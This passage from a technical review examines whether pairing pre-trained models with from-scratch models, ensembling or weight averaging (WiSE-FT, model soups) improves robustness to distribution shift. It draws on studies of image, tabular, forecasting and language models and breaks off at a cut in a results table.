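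The last row of the table is the closest to pairing a pre-trained model with a from-scratch one, because the ResNet-50 had seen only ImageNet and its partners had learned from other data. But its four models differ greatly:

| Partner | Exposure to ImageNet's training data | Exactly one model wrong | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | Trained on it after pre-training | 12.5% | 79.7% |
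| CLIP, small | Linear probing | 16.9% | 80.4% |
| CLIP, large | None (zero-shot) | 21.4% | 83.2% |
| ALIGN | None (zero-shot) | 23.0% | 83.4% |

Partners that had learned less from the task's own data had errors that overlapped less with those of the from-scratch model. This fits the earlier argument that a zero-shot model has no exposure to the task's biases, but a comparison of four models that also differ in size and pre-training data can't prove it. ViT-S/16 did no better as a partner than a version of Inception-V3 trained from scratch on ImageNet, which differs from the ResNet-50 in architecture. Both partners had 77.9% accuracy alone and reached 79.7% when paired with the ResNet-50.

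In another experiment relevant to methods like LEVI, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues trained a linear classifier on some of the ResNet-50's features and some of another model's, using no more features in total than the ResNet-50 has. Classifiers trained on these mixtures did better than those trained on either model's full set of features, and mixing in CLIP's features gave the largest gain. The two models had therefore learned partly different things, and a single classifier could use both.

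### Which images does only one model get right?

Andreassen and colleagues, who tracked effective robustness during fine-tuning, also looked at the images that all of their standard ImageNet models misclassified, which made up 4.8% of the test set. A large pre-trained model, fine-tuned only until its effective robustness peaked, got 10% of these images right, or 237 images. Zero-shot CLIP got about 8% right. The 237 images came from 198 classes, and the researchers could find no pattern in them.

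They also measured *dominance probability*, the share of images that the less accurate of two models gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. It was unusually high for the partly fine-tuned model but fell to the level of ordinary ImageNet models by the end of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning to completion therefore seems to make a pre-trained model's errors much less distinctive.

The 237 images are only about 0.5% of the test set. They also show what a pre-trained model can add to models trained on ImageNet alone, but someone who already has a good pre-trained model needs to know what a from-scratch model gets right that the pre-trained one gets wrong.

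*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) compared networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights with networks trained from scratch, using chest X-rays as well as photographs, clip art and sketches. Two fine-tuned networks made very similar mistakes, while a fine-tuned and a from-scratch network disagreed more. The images that only the from-scratch network got right were mostly ambiguous, but it also missed many easy images that the fine-tuned network got right. Much of the extra disagreement therefore came from the from-scratch network failing on images it should have recognised.

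The networks' internal features differed much more than their accuracy would suggest. Neyshabur and colleagues measured how similar the features were on the X-rays, using a scale where 1 means equivalent. For an early block of layers, two fine-tuned networks scored 0.82, while a fine-tuned and a from-scratch network scored 0.001. But two from-scratch networks scored only 0.009, so random starting weights were enough to make features look unrelated. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that this kind of score did not track error overlap well, so different features are weak evidence that networks make different mistakes.

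### Pre-trained models for tables

Outside image classification, there is more evidence of convergence. *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* (Tanna, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested six tabular foundation models, which are pre-trained models for data in rows and columns, such as bank or hospital records. Across 153 classification tasks, the models tended to get the same examples wrong, with a mean Q-statistic of 0.961 and a mean error consistency of 0.856. Combining them may therefore help little, even though no single model was best on every task.

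An error consistency of 0.856 leaves little to gain from choosing between two models. If each is right 88% of the time, which is about the average here, exactly one of them would be right on about 3% of cases. Even a perfect method of choosing would add only about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

Tanna and colleagues tried six ways of combining the models. The best method, which trained a second layer of models on the first layer's predictions, raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points over the strongest single model, at 253 times the compute. Two other methods roughly matched the strongest model, and three were significantly worse. The researchers attribute the overlap between the models to their similar pre-training, which relies heavily on artificially generated tables.

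Two newer models combined more successfully. Jia and Wang (2026), in *Tabra Blends*, averaged a version of Kumo Tabular with a version of LimiX-2, both with frozen weights, on 51 datasets. They divided the reduction in squared error into the two parts described earlier, a gain from disagreement and a penalty for using a weaker partner:

| Partner added to the Kumo model | Gain from disagreement | Penalty for a weaker partner | Net reduction in squared error |
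|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX | 1.24% | 0.16% | 1.08% |
| A larger Kumo ensemble | 0.09% | −0.15% | 0.24% |

LimiX was less accurate than the Kumo model, but it was the more useful partner because its predictions differed more. The larger Kumo ensemble was more accurate, which is why its penalty is negative, but it made almost the same errors. The overlap in errors between pre-trained models therefore varies, and a somewhat weaker model can be the better partner, although the gain here was only about 1%.

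### Language models and shared wrong answers

The largest studies of error overlap are about language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses three datasets. Two of them contain multiple-choice questions, so the researchers could measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
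|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well job applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs. The correlation between two models' errors, measured as differences from the human ratings, was typically about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from quirks in the human ratings, since each quirk shifts every model's measured error in the same direction.

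Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Using a different method, Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models were more similar, on both of the question sets they tested. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Their similarity measure, CAPA, extends error consistency by treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities that the models give to each answer rather than only their top choices.

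These studies probably overstate how much of the overlap is due to similar training. Both compare the models with a baseline in which every wrong answer is equally likely. In a well-written multiple-choice question, one wrong answer is often more plausible than the rest, so even unrelated models would tend to choose it. A mistake in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share an error.

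Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, avoid this problem by estimating how tempting each wrong answer is from the other models' responses. They compared 38 models on ten sets of questions to find what predicts which pairs share the fewest errors. One useful predictor was how well the two models' answers to unrelated prompts could be compressed together, which indicates how much structure their writing has in common. Groups of five models chosen for low similarity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning did not have this benefit.

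Voting among many models often fails to beat the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

More recent models show the same problem on questions without answer options. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, so no method of choosing among their answers could get more than 94.8% right. The 5.2% figure is a rough estimate because it rests on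 17 problems. Chen concludes that combining models rarely beats the best single one unless there is a good way to tell which model to trust on each question.

### Does a from-scratch model escape the convergence?

A from-scratch model can't inherit errors from pre-training data, so it should avoid one cause of the convergence. The image results only partly support this, since even ALIGN and the ResNet-50, which by design shared no training data, had an error consistency of about 0.37 rather than 0. Some images are blurred, ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and models tend to fail on them however they were trained.

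The obvious from-scratch partner for tabular data is boosted decision trees, a standard method that trains many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Tanna and colleagues did not include boosted trees and name this as an open question. The language-model studies compare pre-trained models only with one another, so they can't show whether a from-scratch model would make different errors.

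A from-scratch model may also seem different simply because it is less accurate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how error rates and correlation together determine how often two models fail at once. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of inputs that both get wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

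Models A and B in the first table have error rates of 20% and 30%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.22. If their errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 6% of examples. The correlation adds 4 points, which brings the total to 10%. Halving the correlation would remove only 2 points, and switching to a partner with less correlated errors but a higher error rate could leave the total unchanged.

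Something similar happened in their experiments when pairs of language models judged whether claims were true. The researchers used a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

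Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues paired the ResNet-50 with six much more accurate models trained on other large datasets. These less prominent results are the clearest test of whether a weaker from-scratch model is useful. The table also gives the share of images that only the ResNet-50 got right, calculated from the published figures by subtracting the gap in accuracy from the share of images on which exactly one model was wrong, then halving the result.

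| Stronger model | Accuracy alone | Exactly one model wrong | Only ResNet-50 right | Accuracy of the pair | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 82.9% | 15.9% | 4.6% | 84.3% | +1.4 |
| ALIGN, linear probing | 84.7% | 16.8% | 4.2% | 85.5% | +0.8 |
| CLIP, linear probing | 85.0% | 16.4% | 3.8% | 85.4% | +0.3 |
| ViT-G/14 | 88.9% | 18.0% | 2.6% | 88.4% | −0.5 |
| ViT-H/14 | 88.3% | 16.5% | 2.2% | 87.5% | −0.8 |
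| MPL | 90.2% | 17.4% | 1.7% | 89.0% | −1.3 |

Error inconsistency is about the same in every row, so it can't be used to predict which pairs will work. The larger the share of images that only the ResNet-50 got right, the more the pair gained. When that share was below about 3%, adding the ResNet-50 made the results worse, so disagreement doesn't help if it comes only from one model being worse.

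Both models in these pairs had equal weight, and giving the ResNet-50 less might have avoided some of the losses. The test images were also ID data for the ResNet-50. On OOD data, the share of images that only the weaker model gets right could be larger or smaller, and measuring it requires labels. If the share were 3%, a sample of 200 labelled images would contain only about six of them, too few to tell whether adding the weaker model helps or hurts.

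## Do ensembles add robustness, or only accuracy?

Averaging can raise an ensemble's accuracy on OOD data simply because it raises accuracy in general. The ensemble then moves further along the trend line without gaining effective robustness, which is the distance above the line.

### Ensembles of similar networks

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether ensembles rise above the line. They trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, five of each design, starting from different random weights. Each ensemble averaged the probabilities from four of the five. For comparison they used single models, including the 78 standard ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues had collected and 137 CIFAR-10 models. There were three kinds of OOD test:

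- ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, which repeat the collection procedures of ImageNet and CIFAR-10.
- CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its images from ImageNet.
- The original test images with artificial damage, such as blur or fog.

The ensembles followed the same trend as the single models. On ImageNetV2, Abe and colleagues fitted one line to 93 single models and another to 274 ensembles. The two lines had almost the same slope, and each accounted for about 99% of the variation in error between models. The points were more scattered on CINIC-10, where the lines accounted for 88% and 85%, but ensembles and single models still overlapped. (The paper prints identical statistics for CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10.1, so one set is probably a copying error.)

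Ensembles that mixed different designs also stayed on the line. To build them, the researchers sorted the existing models into groups of similar ID accuracy and drew four at random from each group, so the members often differed in architecture and training settings.

Abe and colleagues also asked whether one larger network could replace an ensemble. WideResNet-18-4 is a ResNet with wider layers, and they compared it with ensembles of two smaller designs:

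| Model | CIFAR-10 (ID) | OOD test | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ResNet-18s, averaged | 94.26% | CIFAR-10.1 | 86.10% |
| One WideResNet-18-4 | 94.28% | CIFAR-10.1 | 86.26% |
| Four VGG-11s, averaged | 93.44% | CINIC-10 | 67.88% |
| One WideResNet-18-4 | 94.32% | CINIC-10 | 68.84% |

The larger network matched the ResNet-18 ensemble on both kinds of data and did slightly better than the VGG-11 ensemble. It also tended to help on the same images as the ensemble. For each image, the researchers measured how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on the probabilities of a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as between two ensembles or two large networks.

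### Does disagreement reveal unfamiliar data?

Members of an ensemble disagree more on OOD data, which might seem to give the ensemble a warning signal that a single model lacks. Abe and colleagues tested this by splitting the ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. They define the uncertainty of a prediction as

U = 1 − Σp²,

where the sum runs over the classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The ensemble's uncertainty is then exactly the members' average uncertainty plus the variance between their predictions. If one model gives two classes 90% and 10% and another gives them 50% each, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.34. The averaged prediction is 70% and 30%, with an uncertainty of 0.42. The remaining 0.08 comes from disagreement.

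Individual members' uncertainty and the disagreement between members were both larger on OOD data. But on ID and OOD images where individual members were equally uncertain, they disagreed about equally. In most cases the difference was a few percent or not statistically significant. Disagreement was higher on OOD data because each member was less sure there, so it added little warning beyond the members' own uncertainty.

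The results for calibration were similar. By one measure, ensembles were somewhat better calibrated on CIFAR-10.1 than their ID calibration would predict, but this advantage did not appear consistently on the other datasets.

Ensembles are still useful. They were more accurate than their members on both old and new data, and Abe and colleagues point out that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) evaluated more than 500 models and also found that ensembling improved overall reliability. However, its reliability score averages five scores, one of which is in-distribution accuracy, so a higher score does not establish greater robustness to new data.

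Abe and colleagues' experiments leave open whether pairing a pre-trained model with a small one trained from scratch adds robustness. They expect their results to depend on the networks being large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and the small model may not be. Their mixed ensembles also varied the members' design, not their training data. Models usually fall along a line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data. An ensemble of models on that line might stay on it, but including a model already above the line could raise the ensemble above it too.

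### Pairing CLIP with a separately trained model

Zero-shot CLIP is well above the line. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) is best known for the weight-averaging method WiSE-FT, but its appendix also reports averaging CLIP's outputs with those of two separately trained EfficientNets, B6 and the larger L2. The EfficientNets were trained with Noisy Student, which adds a large set of images labelled by an earlier model to ImageNet. They are therefore not strictly from-scratch models, but they were trained independently of CLIP.

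The table gives accuracy in percent, with equal weights in each pair.

| Test | CLIP | B6 | CLIP + B6 | L2 | CLIP + L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 76.6 | 86.5 | 86.2 | 88.3 | 87.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 77.7 | 78.7 | 80.8 | 80.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 65.6 | 89.2 | 74.6 | 90.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 47.8 | 63.8 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 58.3 | 69.3 | 69.8 | 73.1 |
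| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 62.3 | 78.6 | 84.7 | 86.5 |
| Average of the five OOD tests | 73.4 | 62.3 | 75.9 | 71.5 | 78.8 |

Wortsman and colleagues report average gains on new data of 13.6 points over EfficientNet-B6 and 6.9 points over EfficientNet-L2, with no loss on ImageNet. Their detailed figures differ slightly. The 13.6-point gain for B6 comes with equal weights, which lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points. For L2, equal weights raised accuracy on new data by 7.3 points and lowered it on ImageNet by 0.9.

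Most of B6's gain came from CLIP being better on new data. CLIP alone scored 11.1 points more than B6, and the pair beat CLIP by only 2.5 points. CLIP's lead over L2 was just 1.9 points, and that pair beat CLIP by 5.4.

Some of that remaining gain arose because different members were better on different collections. Choosing the better model for each collection would give an average of 74.9% for CLIP and B6, and 77.0% for CLIP and L2. The ensembles beat these averages by 1.0 and 1.7 points. Users seldom know in advance which model suits the new data, so an ensemble that comes close to the better member every time is useful even when it doesn't beat that member.

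Averaging two models can add robustness if each model is more confident where it is more accurate. Wortsman and colleagues checked this for zero-shot CLIP and a linear-probed CLIP trained on ImageNet, measuring confidence by the gap between a model's two highest logits. The linear-probed model was more confident on ImageNet, and the zero-shot model was more confident on shifted data. When the two disagreed, the average matched the zero-shot model's prediction more often on every out-of-distribution dataset except ImageNetV2, the one most like ImageNet.

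### Was the pair more robust than CLIP?

The ImageNetV2 line from Recht and colleagues gives a rough answer. The EfficientNets are more accurate than the models behind that line, so these distances are approximate:

| Model | Predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy | Actual | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.8% | 70.5% | +5.7 |
| B6 | 75.8% | 77.7% | +1.9 |
| CLIP + B6 | 75.5% | 78.7% | +3.2 |
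| L2 | 77.8% | 80.8% | +3.0 |
| CLIP + L2 | 76.8% | 80.6% | +3.8 |

Each pair's effective robustness falls between those of its two members. Picking one of the two models at random for each image would give an effective robustness halfway between theirs, or 3.8 points for CLIP and B6. Averaging their outputs gave slightly less, but was about 4.6 points more accurate than random picking on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2. This matches what Abe and colleagues found. Averaging raised accuracy along the trend, and the distance above the trend came from the individual models, chiefly CLIP.

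The pair with B6 was 9.6 points more accurate than CLIP on ImageNet but only 0.2 to 2.9 points more accurate on the other four collections, so its extra ID accuracy brought little extra accuracy on new data. It was much more robust than B6, scoring 13.6 points higher on new data with nearly the same ID accuracy. The pair therefore adds robustness for someone who already uses B6, but mainly adds accuracy on familiar data for someone who already uses zero-shot CLIP.

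In the same paper, Wortsman and colleagues also combined zero-shot CLIP with its linear-probed version, which shares CLIP's training history. They averaged the two models' weights, which is the same as averaging their logits because only the final linear layer differs. The linear-probed model scored 85.2% on ImageNet and 72.6% on new data by itself, and the pair scored 83.7% and 75.9%. On new data, a new final layer on CLIP's own features was therefore as good a partner as B6, a separate network with its own training data. B6 was the better partner only on ImageNet.

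L2 helped more than the linear-probed model did, with 78.8% on new data. But L2 was much stronger than B6, especially on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, so its independent training may not be the reason. We can't infer much from either EfficientNet about a small network trained only on the task's data, which would probably be far less accurate than both.

The choice of weights also matters. When B6 had three-quarters of the weight, the pair scored 87.0% on ImageNet, higher than either member, but only 72.9% on new data, slightly below CLIP alone. Someone who chose the weights by ImageNet accuracy would have picked this version over the equally weighted one.

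### Ensembles with different pre-training

Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) varied the pre-training in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*. They started with ResNet-50s pre-trained on JFT, a Google collection of 300 million labelled images. They made 244 specialists by training a general model further on parts of JFT, such as animals or food.

To build an ensemble for a new task, they ranked the specialists with a test that takes little compute, measuring how often an image had the same label as its nearest neighbour in the model's feature space. They fine-tuned each of the best 15 with four settings, then added models one at a time, choosing whichever most reduced the ensemble's loss on held-out data. The comparison ensemble was also allowed 60 fine-tuning runs, but all of them started from the same general model and differed only in their fine-tuning settings.

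The researchers trained both kinds of ensemble on ImageNet and tested them on several shifted versions. The specialists were slightly more accurate on ordinary ImageNet images and, on average, 2.2 points more accurate on the shifted ones. Wortsman and colleagues reported an advantage of only 0.8 to 1.6 points on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, so the advantage must have been larger on the other tests, which used artificially damaged images and video frames.

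An OOD gain well above the ID gain may indicate added robustness. But this comparison is between two ensembles, so it doesn't show how much either improved on its best member. If one of the chosen specialists was already more robust than the general model, the ensemble could have inherited that advantage, as the CLIP pairs did.

Mustafa and colleagues' main experiments covered 19 image tasks with 1,000 training examples each. They concern ordinary accuracy, but they separate several possible sources of an ensemble's gain:

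| Model or ensemble | Mean accuracy over 19 tasks |
|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 70.6% |
| Same pre-trained model, repeated fine-tuning | 74.9% |
| Same pre-trained model, different fine-tuning settings | 75.6% |
| General models pre-trained from different random weights | 76.5% |
| Specialists | 76.4% |
| One much larger ResNet | 76.2% |

Repeated fine-tuning of one pre-trained model accounted for more than 4 of the 6 points gained, though part of that gain may come from selecting the best of many fine-tuned models rather than from averaging. The specialists added less than 2 points more, and general models that differed only in their random starting weights during pre-training did just as well. So separate pre-training runs helped the ensemble, but it is unclear whether different pre-training data did.

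The larger ResNet came close to the best ensembles in the table, although it has 40 times as many parameters as one ResNet-50. Its performance is consistent with Abe and colleagues' result.

Mustafa and colleagues also found that ensembles of models trained from scratch on the same small datasets did worse than a single fine-tuned model, even when the ensembles had many members. Adding a model trained from scratch is therefore unlikely to help a pre-trained image classifier when the task has only about a thousand examples, however different the two models' mistakes are.

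### Tables: foundation models and boosted trees

From-scratch models have a better chance on tabular data, because boosted trees and small neural networks remain competitive there. *Beyond IID* (June 2026) provides the broadest comparison, extending an earlier benchmark, TabArena, to 142 datasets and three ways of separating training from test data. A random split gives ordinary ID data. A temporal split tests the model on dates later than its training data, and a grouped split tests it on groups absent from training, such as new hospitals or countries. The temporal and grouped splits are much closer to real use on new data, though they don't guarantee a large shift.

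The benchmark compares three tabular foundation models with models trained from scratch, including boosted trees and neural networks. The foundation models read the task's training rows as part of their input and make predictions without changing their weights. On half of the datasets, foundation models were significantly better than all the models trained from scratch, and on another fifth, at least one matched the best of them. TabICLv2 came first more often than any other model, on 19% of the datasets.

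From-scratch models did better than foundation models on grouped data and on datasets with more than 100,000 training rows. These were the only two properties that significantly affected the foundation models' rank once the researchers accounted for the others. Some of the researchers develop the foundation models in the comparison, which makes this unfavourable result more credible.

How the data is split can change which model looks best. On two grouped datasets, the researchers ranked the models under both a grouped split and a random one. The correlations between the two rankings were only 0.49 and 0.60, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A pairing that looks best on randomly split data might therefore be a poor choice for a new hospital.

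*Beyond IID* compares foundation models with from-scratch models but doesn't combine the two kinds, though it does combine differently tuned versions of the same from-scratch model. Neither kind is better on every dataset, so choosing between them for each dataset would be worthwhile. That result is weaker evidence for averaging them, because averaging helps only if they make different errors on the rows of one dataset.

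*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that tabular foundation models may not be especially robust members of an ensemble. It uses three datasets with real shifts, covering credit, voting and lead levels in children's blood. Every foundation model did worse on the shifted data, by 0.003 to 0.060 on the study's scale. The relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance known from older tabular models also held for the foundation models.

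If that pattern holds more widely, a tabular foundation model lacks the advantage that CLIP brings to an ensemble, and combining it with boosted trees would probably add accuracy rather than effective robustness. A possible explanation is that a tabular foundation model needs the task's labelled data to make predictions, so it can pick up the same spurious features as a from-scratch model, whereas zero-shot CLIP uses none of that data.

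### Forecasting and recommendations

*Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) combines 11 forecasters on about 90,000 time series. One, Chronos-Bolt, is pre-trained, and the rest are statistical methods, boosted trees and neural networks trained from scratch. Combining forecasts was typically more accurate than using a single model.

The tests used the last stretch of each series, which is new in time but may follow the same patterns as the earlier data. The result therefore concerns future values in general, rather than data chosen to be different. Because the ensemble includes ten other models, we can't tell from its gain how much Chronos-Bolt contributes. Measuring that would require testing the ensemble without Chronos-Bolt and, separately, with an additional forecaster trained from scratch in its place.

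*Enhancing Transformer-Based Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Modi and Pan, 2025) added statistical methods to foundation models to predict electricity demand in Belgium. One technique fits a statistical model to the foundation model's errors. The hybrids consistently beat the foundation models alone for both near and more distant forecasts. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one dataset and the main comparison is with the foundation model rather than with whichever of the two models is better by itself. The statistical model alone might do well here, since electricity demand follows strong daily and weekly cycles that a simple statistical model can often predict.

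In recommendation, the field closest to LEVI's film ratings, *Can LLMs Outshine Conventional Recommenders?* (2025) compares language models with conventional recommenders at predicting clicks and the next item a user will choose. It describes integrating language models into conventional recommenders as promising, but it measures accuracy and speed rather than robustness to a shift in the data.

A later study, *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), shows why a second language model may be a poor partner for this purpose. It compares the brands that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models recommend. The recommendations overlapped by only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical sets, yet the models shared 95.1% of their failure modes. Most often, neither model found the brand at all, and combining their answers can't recover a brand that both missed. A conventional recommender trained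 on a shop's own sales might include that brand, but the study doesn't test one.

### An experiment to isolate training history

Suppose that a large pre-trained model P does better on new data when paired with a small from-scratch model S. The gain might come from S's training history, but the pair also has more parameters than P, and averaging any two models tends to cancel some of their random errors. S may also have a design that suits the task. Each explanation needs its own comparison, on the same ID and OOD data:

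| Compare P + S with | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The better of P and S alone | One member was already better on the new data |
| A larger pre-trained model with the pair's ID accuracy | The pair has more capacity |
| Two separately trained versions of P | Averaging cancels random errors |
| P plus a pre-trained version of the same small network | The small network has a useful design |

The last comparison is the most informative because both partners would have the same design, size and training on the task, but only one would have been pre-trained on general data. If P + S still did better on new data, and the two pairs were equally accurate on familiar data, training from scratch would be the most likely reason.

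For numerical predictions, one can calculate the contribution of training history exactly. Take two versions of one network design, one pre-trained and one from scratch, and train each many times. Let E_PP be the mean squared error of a pair of pre-trained models, E_SS that of a pair of from-scratch models, and E_PS that of a mixed pair. The squared-error formula for averages then gives

E_PS = (E_PP + E_SS)/2 − D/4.

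D is the mean squared difference between the two kinds' average predictions, with each average taken over many training runs. Random differences between runs affect both sides of the comparison equally, so the mixed pair's gain of D/4 comes only from the difference in training history.

The mixed pair still has to beat the better of the two unmixed pairs. If that is the pre-trained pair, this requires

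D > 2(E_SS − E_PP).

Suppose the pre-trained pair has a squared error of 1.00 and the from-scratch pair has 1.20. D must then be more than 0.40, so the two kinds' typical film ratings must differ by more than 0.63 stars (root mean square). Roh and colleagues tested a pair of fine-tuned T5x models and a mixed pair, but no from-scratch pair, so we can't calculate D from their figures.

No such formula exists for classification accuracy, so researchers have to run the comparisons directly. The test would reveal more if they planted a spurious feature in the pre-training data but not in the task's data, as happened by accident with the tennis balls, and then tested on images where that feature misleads the pre-trained model. If a from-scratch partner works by offsetting faults inherited from pre-training, it should help much more on those images than the pre-trained small network does. On images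 without the planted feature, the two partners should do about equally well.

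## Can the models' weights be averaged instead?

Unlike output averaging, weight averaging leaves only one model to run. It works well between versions of the same pre-trained model, but it can't include a small network trained from scratch. It is therefore an alternative to combining the pre-trained model with such a network.

### Averaging a model with its own fine-tuned version

WiSE-FT, the method of Wortsman and colleagues that served as a baseline in the LEVI tests, has two steps:

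1. Fine-tune a zero-shot model such as CLIP on the task's data, keeping a copy of the original weights θ₀ alongside the new weights θ₁.
2. Average each parameter across the two copies: θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

The mixing coefficient α runs from 0 (the zero-shot model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). If fine-tuning moved a parameter from 0.2 to 0.6, an α of 0.5 sets it to 0.4. Trying another α requires no further training. The table shows the results for CLIP ViT-B/16, a mid-sized version of CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet. The last column averages the results on the five OOD collections described in the first section.

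| α | ImageNet (ID) | Five OOD collections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| 0.25 | 77.8% | 63.0% |
| 0.4 | 80.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| 0.7 | 82.6% | 60.6% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3% | 53.8% |

At α = 0.5, the averaged model beat both originals on ImageNet and on each of the five collections. Picking one of the two originals at random for each image would have given 56.0% on the OOD collections, 7 points less than the averaged model.

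The averaged model's OOD accuracy is 9.2 points higher than the fine-tuned model's, while its ID accuracy is only 0.4 points higher, so nearly all of the gain is added robustness. By the ImageNetV2 line from Recht and colleagues, zero-shot CLIP has an effective robustness of about 6.3 points, the fine-tuned model 0.9 and the averaged model 2.3. The averaged model therefore falls between the two models it combines, as CLIP's pairs with the EfficientNets did.

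Those pairs allow a direct comparison with a separately trained partner. With the larger CLIP used there, WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on new data, while averaging the outputs of CLIP and EfficientNet-B6 gave 86.2% and 75.9%. CLIP's own fine-tuned copy was therefore a slightly better partner than B6, and averaging the weights leaves only one model to run. EfficientNet-L2, a much stronger network, was a better partner than either on both ImageNet and new data.

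WiSE-FT also makes fine-tuning less sensitive to the learning rate. Wortsman and colleagues found that two learning rates could give ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other but OOD accuracies up to 8 points apart, so ID results could not identify the better setting. Averaging with the original weights recovered most of the lost robustness even at a learning rate that had done badly. Choosing α from ImageNet accuracy causes a milder version of the same problem. In the table, ImageNet accuracy is highest at an α of about 0.7, but using that value loses almost 3 points on new data. The researchers recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the new data.

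### Why the models need a shared starting point

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a network that doesn't work. For example, suppose networks A and B each have two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input x by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. Network A has weights 1 and −1, so it computes the absolute value of x. Network B has the same units in the opposite order, with weights −1 and 1, so it computes the same function. Averaging the networks' outputs still gives the absolute value of x, but averaging their weights makes both weights 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

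In a real network, the random starting weights help determine which unit performs which function. Wortsman and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting weights produced a network that did no better than guessing. Loss is low at both ends of the line between two such networks' weights and high in the middle.

Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights are different because they start with the same units in the same roles. Neyshabur and colleagues, discussed earlier, found that error stays low along the straight line between the weights of two such models. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP twice on ImageNet and measured loss and error across the plane containing the original weights and the two fine-tuned sets. On both familiar and unfamiliar images, loss and error formed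 a basin, and none of the three models was at its lowest point. An average could therefore be better than any of them. Averaging tended to help more when the two fine-tuning runs had moved the weights in more different directions.

A small network trained from scratch meets neither condition. LEVI's four-layer convolutional network has no parameters that correspond to those of its vision transformer, so their weights can't be averaged. A T5x trained from random weights has parameters that match the pre-trained T5x one for one, but the two models started from different weights, and the loss would probably be high at points between their final weights.

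Reordering units can sometimes remove that barrier. For example, swapping B's two units would make it identical to A. But this requires layers of the same shape and units that do similar things, and networks with different designs and different training have neither. The more recent methods in this section, up to 2026, don't relax this requirement. They all combine models that share one design and one set of pre-trained weights. One could train the large model to imitate the small one's predictions, but that is further training rather than averaging.

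### Model soups and their successors

A *model soup* averages several fine-tuned versions of one pre-trained model. Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the most accurate version and discard the rest, so the ingredients may already exist. A *uniform soup* averages all of them. A *greedy soup* is more selective:

1. Measure every version's accuracy on labelled data held out from training, and sort the versions from best to worst.
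2. Start the soup with the best version.
3. Average in the next version. Keep it if the soup's held-out accuracy does not fall, and remove it otherwise.
4. Repeat step 3 to the end of the list.

A greedy soup can't be worse than the best single version on the held-out data. Wortsman and colleagues tested both kinds of soup with 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP ViT-B/32, a smaller model than the one above. They held out about 2% of ImageNet's training images to build the greedy soup.

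| Model | ImageNet (ID) | Five OOD collections |
|---|---|---|
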